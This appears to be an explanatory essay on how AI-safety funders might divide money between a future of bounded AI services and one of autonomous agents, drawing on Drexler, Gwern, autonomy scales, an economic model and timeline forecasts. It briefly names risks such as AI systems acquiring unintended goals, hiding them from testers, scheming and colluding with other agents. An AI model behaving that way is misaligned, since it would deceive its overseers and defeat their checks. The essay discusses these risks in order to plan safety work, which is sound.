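# Dividing AI safety effort between a future of AI services and a future of AI agents

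## What are a services world and an agentic world?

Foundations, governments and AI companies fund AI safety, the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. What they should fund depends partly on the form that advanced AI takes. In a services world, it remains mostly a collection of bounded services, which complete the tasks people set and then stop. In an agentic world, it becomes mostly agents, systems that pursue goals over long stretches with little supervision. Funders must commit money before knowing which kind will dominate, because research takes years to produce anything usable.

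An invented case keeps the decision concrete. A foundation has 100 units of money to spend on AI safety. One group of applicants wants to study how criminals misuse AI tools, and who should pay when a chain of automated services fails. Another group wants to find out whether AI systems pick up goals in training that their developers never intended, and how anyone could supervise a system that works alone for a week. The foundation cannot fund both groups in full. (The figure of 100 illustrates the reasoning and estimates nothing.)

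### AI as a stock of services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out a model called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. It responded to a view then common in AI safety, that advanced AI would arrive as a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could learn almost anything a person can, improve itself, and act on the world in pursuit of its own goals.

In this model, a service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. The standard example is translation, where the job ends once the text has been put into another language. A better translator would know more history, chemistry and psychology, perhaps more than any human, but developers who optimise it for quality and efficiency direct all that knowledge towards translating. Safety researchers worry about "instrumental" goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because they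 help with almost any open-ended aim. Drexler argues that pursuing them would only worsen performance on a task with limited time and resources.

Drexler uses AI research and development to explain how bounded services could add up to general intelligence. If advances in AI let people automate every human task piece by piece, then they can automate AI research the same way, because it consists of human tasks such as designing networks, choosing training settings, testing, and upgrading systems already in use. Each gain speeds up the next. By 2019 automated search had already found some network designs and training algorithms that beat the existing ones. The eventual result is a stock of services that includes the service of developing new services. A client who needs a system for a task that nobody has automated asks for one, and the development services build and test it. No single system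 has to be general, because the generality lies in the whole stock and in the process that extends it. In a talk under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler remarked that the "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as the "general" in AGI.

In a services world, agents are one product among many. Drexler is happy to call self-driving cars agents, since they plan and act, but he denies that anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals to get the benefits of advanced AI. One worry is that a superintelligent system told only to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that no plausible path of development treats biomedical research as one task for one generic system. Modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients are different jobs, and the law already requires human oversight of several of them. AI could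 speed up all of these jobs without any system having the goal "cure cancer".

Drexler was recommending this path as well as describing it, and he hedged the description. He saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected someone to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He claimed more firmly that powerful services will come first, or readily could, and that people can use them to defend themselves against dangerous agents later. He has largely kept to this view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement, he holds that the workflows the industry calls "agentic" organise task-focused behaviour rather than autonomous pursuit of goals. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with sensing, before ChatGPT, that humanity's first contact with powerful AI would be with many interacting services. Clark co-founded the AI company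 Anthropic, so the credit carries some weight, but it covers only first contact, and the foundation's money has to be useful for what comes afterwards.

### The pull towards agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, who writes about AI under a pseudonym, makes the best-known case against a lasting services world. It criticizes the idea of "tool AI", which it traces to Holden Karnofsky. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the answer to a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. For example, Google Maps is a tool, and a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern argues that agents are better than tools at both acting and learning.

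The argument about acting starts from the slowness of people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a firm gains by speeding up one part of a process. If the human part takes a share h of the original time, even an infinitely fast machine makes the whole process at most 1/h times faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. As the machine improves, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, and the firm has more to gain from removing the person. Removing the person can also improve accuracy. In "advanced chess", which people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Customers also mostly want the outcome rather than advice, just as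 a driver would rather arrive than receive excellent directions.

The less familiar argument, about learning, is that a system needs fewer examples if it can choose them. Gwern cites a toy problem in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, to place a cut-off point on a line to within 1 percent of the line's length, a learner needs something like 100 random examples, but only about seven if it picks each one to halve the remaining interval. A system can gain the same advantage by choosing which experiment to run, how long to compute or which database to consult. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from records of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

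There is also a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. Gwern states that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also leaves out any accidents that the agent's extra freedom might cause, because it covers only performance.

Gwern concludes that users, firms and armies will prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse. Law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop adoption, but the pressure to adopt agents remains. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, also argues that companies build agents because customers want them. How strong this pressure has been in practice is an empirical question.

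The learning argument is a weaker objection to the services model than it first appears, because most of its examples (selecting training data, searching over network designs, self-play) describe how developers build a system, which Drexler counts as a development service. AlphaGo learned by acting, but the finished program plays a game and stops. The argument about acting is harder for him to answer because it concerns systems in use. He replies that competition will push fast, tactical decisions over to machines, but that strategic decisions leave people time to compare options and matter enough that people will want to. Much therefore depends on how many valuable jobs require decisions as fast as those in high-frequency trading, and how many involve decisions that a board can spend a week on.

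### Definitions

Researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and draws four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the world), goal complexity and generality. A system can have much of one property and little of another. A self-driving taxi, for example, has high autonomy but low generality, because it steers without help but can only drive. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agent products, uses a very similar list. For dividing a budget, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system with tools that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, and to treat agency as a matter of degree.

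In a services world, most AI work is done by systems that deliver a bounded result for a set task and then stop. In an agentic world, most of it is done by systems that pursue goals over many steps without a person approving each one. Both worlds contain both kinds of system. People in an agentic world will still use translation services, for example. The shift is the change from a services world to an agentic world. Its date depends on the test used, and a test based on spending could give a date years apart from one based on hours of work.

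These definitions differ somewhat from Drexler's. He would call a system that spends two days on a fixed programming task a service, even though it takes hundreds of steps that nobody approves. There are also other reasons to doubt that the division is this clean. For example, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses.

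A safety portfolio is how a funder, an organisation or the whole field divides money and people among kinds of safety work. Robust work is safety work that is useful in both worlds.

### Safety work for each world

A services world would still have dangers, and Drexler gave a chapter to them, including more powerful criminals, addictive products and linked services that together begin to behave like an agent nobody designed. He thinks the problem of what AI systems might choose to do becomes fairly tractable in such a world, and the main concern becomes what people will do with them. The table sorts safety work by the world in which it matters most.

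| Where it matters most | Safety work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Services world | Preventing misuse | People choose the tasks, so harm depends heavily on who orders what. |
| Services world | Failures of combined systems | Services that pass their own tests can still go wrong when one feeds another. |
| Services world | Liability | Several firms supply parts of one result, and a victim may not know whom to sue. |
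| Services world | Concentration of power | Obedient services strengthen whoever controls them. |
| Agentic world | Learned goals | Training may produce a goal that developers did not intend, and long independent action gives it room to do damage. |
| Agentic world | Deception | A system with such a goal may hide it from the people testing it. |
| Agentic world | Oversight of long unsupervised work | Errors can pile up before anyone looks. |
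| Agentic world | Interaction among agents | Agents with different owners may collude, compete harmfully or fail to coordinate. |
| Both (robust work) | Evaluations | Developers and regulators need to know what a system can do before its release. |
| Both (robust work) | Security | Thieves can steal, and intruders can tamper with, either kind of system. |
| Both (robust work) | Interpretability | Knowledge of a model's internal workings helps to explain faults in services and to detect hidden goals in agents. |
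| Both (robust work) | Incident reporting | Developers can learn from one another's failures whichever kind of system failed. |

The sorting is a matter of judgement, and some rows are less certain than others. Concentration of power belongs fairly clearly with services. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI that only answers questions could give its operator a decisive advantage even when it works exactly as intended. Liability is the least certain entry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a problem of governing agents, and the AI Agent Index finds that responsibility for agents' risks is already spread across several companies, none of which controls the whole. A funder could reasonably move liability into the robust group.

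Work on agents also keeps some value if services prevail, so a foundation that prepares for the wrong world does not waste all of its funding. Drexler wants studies of which combinations of design and task become dangerous, and of how competitive selection could produce scheming behaviour in systems that nobody meant to be agents. His later essay still counts deceptive alignment as a real risk, meaning that a system only appears to share its developers' aims.

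Robust work need not be equally useful in both worlds. The AI Agent Index notes that an agent's risks depend on its tools and on how much autonomy its user allows, so testing the underlying model is not enough. A test suite for a chat service reveals little about the same model when it has a browser and a company credit card. Testers who move from services to agents can probably reuse more of their skills than their tests.

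A funder could support work in every category of a more familiar list of risks and still prepare for only a services world or only an agentic one. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, sorts emerging risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic harms, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Malfunctions would include both a translation service's error on a drug label and an agent's deletion of a hospital's records.

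### What hedging means here

An investor hedges by taking a second position that gains when the first one loses. A wheat farmer who fears that prices will fall can sell part of the harvest in advance at a fixed price. If the market falls, the contract makes up some of the loss in cash on a known date.

Hedging safety effort means funding some work for the world one thinks less likely, so that someone is prepared if it arrives. Suppose the foundation puts 80 of its 100 units into misuse and liability and 20 into the oversight of agents, and agents come to dominate. A financial hedge would then pay out, but the foundation has only what the 20 units of research produced, which may be an excellent method of supervision or nothing at all. The foundation also cannot easily buy more protection at the last moment, as a trader can, because research experience takes years to build.

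The losses also fall on different people, since a farmer hedges his own income while the foundation is trying to protect a public that had no say in the split. Other funders' choices matter for the same reason, because their work can protect that public too. Anyone can use a published method for supervising agents, unlike a neighbour's wheat contract, which does nothing for the farmer. If other funders already cover agents well, the foundation may hedge the field's portfolio best by putting all its own money into services, even if that would look reckless from its own accounts alone.

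Robust work, such as better security, is useful in either world. This makes it unlike the farmer's contract, because he regrets having sold early if wheat prices rise. A foundation that pays for robust work still gives up whatever more specialised work the same money would have bought.

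## Do real AI systems fall into one world or the other?

Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, fits the definitions of both a service and an agent. A customer pays for access and types a request, and the program returns a change to some software and stops. To make that change, it reads files, edits code and runs commands, possibly without the customer approving any of those steps.

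A funder could classify Claude Code as a service based on its typical use or as an agent based on its longest runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code's median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. By January, roughly one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The figures on supervision are also mixed. New users let the program run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users had stopped checking each step in advance and were watching for trouble instead.

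A program can evidently make most of the small choices in a job while a person keeps most of the large ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These shares are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the decisions.

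### The properties that "agent" bundles together

Even the companies that sell agents define them differently, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's definition concerns the outcome: an agent accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf. Anthropic's concerns control: the language model directs its own process and its use of tools. A program that booked flights by following a fixed script would arguably pass OpenAI's test and fail Anthropic's. (For its February study, Anthropic used a looser definition again, under which any AI system with tools that let it take actions is an agent.)

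The division between services and agents bundles at least six properties, and different safety work depends on each.

| Property | What it describes | Safety work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | How much work one request sets off | Oversight of long unsupervised work |
| Freedom to choose steps | Whether the system or a person works out how to reach the result | Tests for harmful or unexpected methods |
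| Persistence and memory | What carries over once a job ends | Detection of slow changes in behaviour |
| Breadth of permissions | Which files, accounts and machines the system can reach | Security and access control |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person | Review procedures that people can keep up with |
| Goals of its own | Whether the system pursues aims that nobody gave it | Research on learned goals and deception |

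A system at the oil company ExxonMobil has some of these properties and lacks others. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which finds and repairs gaps in the data from drilling sensors. A user can ask it to "find and fix data gaps", and a supervising agent splits the request among narrower agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and another starts a job that fills in the missing data.

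The system therefore has considerable freedom to choose its steps, but its tasks are short. Each narrow agent reasons through only three or four steps, because language models become unreliable over longer chains. The system does not continuously monitor itself or adapt. Its engineers limit its permissions by passing the requester's identity to every tool. A person approves consequential actions, because a badly run repair can corrupt other systems that use the same data. The users supply the goal, but a diagram of the system cannot show whether training has left the underlying model with any others.

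ExxonMobil could change one of these properties without changing the others. Zheng and colleagues note that the same system could recommend repairs and leave people to carry them out. It would then look much more like a service, even though its models and planning skill would be the same. The company could reverse the change at any time.

### Grading autonomy in levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues that names the user's role at each level: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

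Other schemes from 2026 are designed to avoid summarizing a system in a single number. Zheng and colleagues use two scales, one for what a system can do and one for what its owner allows. The data-repair system is capable of level 4, pursuing a goal without supervision, but the company runs it at level 3, with a person supervising. A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but runs at level 2, where it only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels for scientific work and recommends that researchers report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives each of an assistant's skills its own level. A skill moves up only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded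 permission, and it drops back automatically if quality falls.

These schemes are more informative than a choice between "service" and "agent", but their numbers are not comparable. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as how complex a task can become before an agent stops succeeding, which Zheng and colleagues would call capability. Such measurements also lean heavily towards programming. Wang and colleagues found that 43 sets of test tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of employment in the United States. Management made up 1.4 percent of the test examples, although 88 percent of management work is digital. The ExxonMobil levels have a different weakness: they rest on one company's judgement of its own systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave for later the question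 of how much such judgements vary.

Members of the public also think AI should do more in some areas of life than in others, a difference that a single scale would hide. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. Each person read nine short scenarios, each from a different area of life, such as travel, money or mental health, and rated how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average ratings ranged from 2.40 for travel to 1.51 for mental health.

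People who wanted the AI to take the lead also tended to want it to do more of the work. Their desire for collaboration, however, had almost no relation to how much automation they wanted, once the researchers had adjusted for the other answers. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has four parts. Execution is how much of the work the AI does, collaboration is how far the person stays involved, leadership is how far the AI directs the activity, and authority is who has the final say over consequential actions.

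The evidence for authority is thinner than for the rest because it comes from written answers rather than a rating scale. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but to ask before confirming one. Participants explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8 percent of the usable answers. They were judging imaginary agents, and about 88 percent of them considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. The survey supports separating how much an AI does from how far it leads, but it is a poor guide to how many people would insist on making the final decision.

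### One general model under many services

The criticism that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models rests largely on a hypothetical calculation. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, firms would start with the most profitable tasks and might take decades to reach the rest. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs only $1 billion. Automation could then spread very quickly once the model exists. Only a few firms could afford to train such a model, and a fault in it might carry over to every service built on it.

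After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Drexler revisited his report and admitted that he had not foreseen a single model that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his report's abstract model had survived, because companies still adapt general models to focused roles, and generality makes that easier. He conceded more on his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services, judging that language models undercut it significantly, though not decisively. He also observed that a model with no goals can still play the part of a system with goals if someone prompts it to. A services world built on such models would therefore already contain most of what someone needs to make an agent.

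In his reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, and he does not claim that a human must always stay in the loop. But he thinks that training a large model to make predictions on a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computation into ability, and that making the model act can require only a small addition. On this view, an agent is mostly a tool, and its intelligence comes mainly from the predictive training. Barak put the share of GPT-3.5's computation that went into the predictive model at 99.9 percent.

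If Barak is right, research on the underlying model, such as interpretability, should remain useful when a company turns that model into an agent. But the 99.9 percent figure describes an old system, and the share would be lower for any model whose developers spent heavily on training it to act. Computation is also a poor measure of danger. A few lines of software that connect a model to a bank account use almost no computation, but they change how much an error can cost.

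### General capability from many limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a future that fits neither world well. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. The paper gives the example of a financial report that a group of agents can produce but no member could produce alone. One agent takes the request and sends a second to search for market news and company filings. A third pulls the revenue and income figures out of the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to find trends, and the first combines the results.

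Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so firms will buy cheaper specialist ones and software to route work among them. Common protocols already let agents find and call one another. They acknowledge drawing on Drexler, whose services also add up to general capability, but differ from him on what the network might do as a whole. It might come to set objectives and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as physical errands, which they would still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI. A safety team could test every agent in the network and still miss how the agents behave as a group.

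The financial report illustrates a division of labour, which is far short of general intelligence. The need for it is also shrinking as single products take on more kinds of work. Anthropic found that people already use Claude Code to analyse data and write documents. The argument from cost is harder to dismiss, but cheap specialists could equally remain separate services. Tomašev and colleagues present the hypothesis as a possibility worth preparing for, and the evidence supports no more than that. They mention that agents copied from one base model may coordinate more easily. Copying would also spread any fault in the base model through the whole network.

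### Planning with only two worlds

Suppose the foundation with 100 units asks one panel to judge proposals about services and another to judge proposals about agents. A researcher applies for money to study how carefully people review repair jobs when a system like ExxonMobil's sends them forty a day. Neither panel funds the study, because the services panel thinks it is about agents and the agents panel sees a bounded tool with a human in charge. Yet Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at their lower three levels of permission, the highest of which is this kind of supervised action. They also rated the data-repair system a level more capable than any of its component agents, so a tester who examined the agents one at a time would underrate the whole system.

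Robust work causes a different mistake, which is one of arithmetic. Say the foundation gives 40 units to work for a services world, 30 to work for an agentic world and 30 to robust work. It may then tell its board that 70 units protect against one future and 60 against the other, as though it had 130 to spend. Both figures are correct taken singly, but the board cannot add them up. The 60 may also be too high. If 20 of the robust units pay for tests that work only on chat services, just 10 carry over to agents, and the cover for an agentic world is 40. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

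A foundation can also go wrong by waiting for agents to "arrive" before it funds work on agent safety, because most of the change could be over by then. Companies change permissions one system at a time, and under a scheme like the one in *The Digital Apprentice* they would do it one skill at a time. Anthropic reports that even the longest Claude Code runs grew smoothly in length between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival either.

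A rough division between services and agents can still guide a budget, because budgets are also rough. Sorting systems by six properties with two settings each would give 64 kinds, and a budget of 100 units split evenly would leave about one and a half units for each. The division also concerns most of the work rather than every product, just as people can call a region rural without classifying every house in it.

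The properties also tend to change together in practice, even though an owner can separate them. Among developers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A forecast that tasks will get longer is therefore some evidence that approval will get rarer, and a funder can reasonably plan for both together.

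Classifying a system as a service or an agent is least useful for predicting whether it has goals of its own. Such goals would come from training, and a company can put the same trained model into a translation service and into an agent with a credit card. Research on learned goals still belongs mainly under the agentic heading, but a funder who drops it whenever services look likely would be ignoring a fault that both products could share.

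## How likely is the shift to agents, and when?

Research on learned goals is worth some funding in either world, but the value of most of the foundation's other grants depends on whether agents will take over most AI work, and how soon. A prediction such as "the shift will probably happen by 2030" is little help, because one forecaster may mean that agents will be good enough by then and another that most companies will be using them. Forecasters need to specify which work counts, how to measure it (in hours, spending or number of tasks) and what share counts as "most". They also need to specify what they assume governments and AI companies will do in the meantime, because a date based on no new restrictions is likely to be too early if restrictions come.

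### Three tests of the shift

The capability test is met when agents could do most of the work people use AI for, over many steps and without a person approving each one. The delegation test is met when people hand most of that work to agents. The dependence test is met when institutions can no longer easily take the work back, perhaps because the staff who used to do it have left.

Imagine an insurance company whose agents could handle most claims in 2027. The company waits for its regulator and its lawyers, and hands over most claims in 2030. It keeps its old claims department in reserve until 2033, then closes it. Three forecasters who predicted the shift for 2027, 2030 and 2033 could all be right about this company, each by a different test. (The dates are invented.)

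ExxonMobil and Anthropic already show a gap between the first two tests. ExxonMobil runs its data-repair system at one level of autonomy below what the system can handle. Anthropic is a more striking case, because few companies have better agents or more reason to use them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. But people remained in control, and most of the gain came from using AI as a research assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

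The tests need not be met in this order. A hospital could come to depend on one agent that schedules its operating theatres while agents still do only a small share of AI work overall. A careless firm could also hand over work that agents cannot yet do properly. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog essay from November 2026, makes similar distinctions in discussing superintelligence. It separates the time until a system has some ability from the time until it affects the physical world, and both from a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A point of no return is far more extreme than an insurer without a claims department, but the reason for separating the dates is the same.

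### How strong is the economic pull?

Gwern argued that competition would draw firms from tools to agents. Sytsma (2025) estimated how much an economy might gain from that change in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. The report compares two extremes, a Tool World in which AI only helps people and an Agent World in which AI agents can multiply and can completely replace human workers and researchers.

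The two worlds have different equations for total output, Y:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does, which Sytsma let vary from 1 to 10. The exponent α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. In Tool World, the labour force can grow only as fast as the population, but in Agent World a country can also add to it by buying computers.

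The number of agents depends on how much the country spends on computing hardware (0.3 to 10 percent of output) and on how many agents each unit of hardware can run, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold. The price of hardware falls 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents each unit can run. This assumption represents agents helping to create more agents.

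AI also affects how fast technology improves. More researchers produce more ideas, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. In Tool World, an AI assistant makes a human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing a new set of uncertain values each time. Output grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The average gap was therefore 3.8 percentage points, while the median gap was 2.6. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of the difference between the average and median gaps. They also inflate the estimate that Agent World's economy would be about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. Compounding the median growth rates for twenty years gives a ratio of only about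 1.65.

Tool World outperformed Agent World in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In these runs agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. This result seems possible because the research formula for Agent World leaves out the boost that human researchers get from AI assistants in Tool World, so a country with hardly any agents does its research almost unaided.

Sytsma also estimated what a country would give up by going without agents until 2045. For Tool World to be equally attractive, its other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the small chance of explosive growth. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, because one of those advantages might be avoiding a catastrophe. But the model also shows a strong incentive to hurry,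 since in the median case, if agents can start to multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP.

These results measure an incentive, not the probability of the shift. Tools win in 2 percent of the combinations of values Sytsma chose, but the other 98 percent is not the chance that agents prevail. Sytsma calls the values for agents' productivity and computing needs "highly speculative" and those for their self-replication "pure speculation". The assumptions also largely determine the direction of the result, as Sytsma acknowledges, because only Tool World has to rely on a slowly growing human workforce.

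The assumptions mostly favour agents. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so no agent in the model causes a disaster. In the model, workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into others, and agents are perfect substitutes for people, although studies of current AI suggest that it works better alongside people than in place of them. Agent World is also much more extreme than an agentic world, where agents need only do most AI work.

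One result does bear on timing. Growth barely improved in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up at least 90 percent, Agent World's annual growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. If anything like this is true, the benefit of handing research to agents grows as more of it is handed over.

### Turning a yearly chance into a date

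A simple way to forecast the shift is to estimate the chance that it happens in any one year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the foundation's staff put this at 20 percent. The chance of no shift in three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so the chance that it happens within three years is about 49 percent. Adding 20 percent three times would wrongly give 60 percent. In general, if the yearly chance is a constant p, the chance of the shift within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

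The yearly chance of a shift to agents should rise over time, because each firm that hands work to agents puts more pressure on its rivals, agents get cheaper, and managers learn from other people's mistakes. A constant chance better suits events such as earthquakes in a simple model, where a quiet decade doesn't change the next year's risk. In the table, the rising chance starts at 10 percent and goes up by 10 percentage points a year. All the numbers are illustrative.

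| Year | Constant yearly chance | Shift by then | Rising yearly chance | Shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 50% | 85% |

The two forecasts give nearly the same chance of a shift within the first three years, but they differ on what to expect if those years pass without one. The chance of a shift in the fourth year is still 20 percent if the annual chance is constant, but 40 percent if it rises, four times what it was in the first year. In the rising case, a foundation that relaxed because nothing had happened would be doing so when a shift was more likely than in any earlier year.

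There is also an opposite effect, because the staff do not know the true yearly chance and a quiet period is some evidence that it is low. If they start out thinking that 10 percent and 30 percent are equally likely, their average estimate is 20 percent. After three years without a shift, the lower figure is about twice as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to about 16 percent. Whether the foundation should worry more or less after a quiet period depends on what happened during it. If agents improved and spread without quite passing the test, the foundation should worry more.

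### What forecasters have predicted

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts three milestones, all about AI's abilities.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. |
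| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These forecasts relied mainly on measurements of how long a task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

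The uplift method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. But the starting point is uncertain. An earlier METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's employees had reported about 4 times. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2, with nothing else changed, delays the date by about a year.

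Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60 percent chance that an Automated Coder would exist by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance that one would exist by January 2035. He had lowered both figures from his model results, which he thought were too confident. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project attributed much of the disagreement between his two colleagues to their intuitions about how quickly coding agents would improve.

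Less than three months later, in November, the group changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

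Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent under even the group's most aggressive model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 percent of their scenario's pace. By November, they judged that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

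A forecast that changes this much in a few months may change again. The new evidence comes from a single company, and outsiders can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. The essay *Quickly, There’s No Time* accepts the direction of the change but gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. It also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come after 2027.

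These milestones all differ from the shift to agents. A company that would rather lose its programmers than its AI might still have a person approve every important change. Agents could also take over most AI work long before they match top experts at everything, since most of what people ask of AI does not need a top expert. The dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI may therefore be too late for the capability test and too early for the dependence test. The AI Futures Project also made its August forecasts assuming that development goes as fast as technically feasible, which leaves out some of the main reasons for delay.

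Other well-known forecasts have the same problem. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a long-running question about the first general AI system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. But an office could hand over nearly all its work to agents that couldn't assemble the car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, has come closer by asking what share of American working hours will be assisted by generative AI. However, an hour spent asking a chatbot questions counts as much towards that share as an hour of work done entirely by agents.

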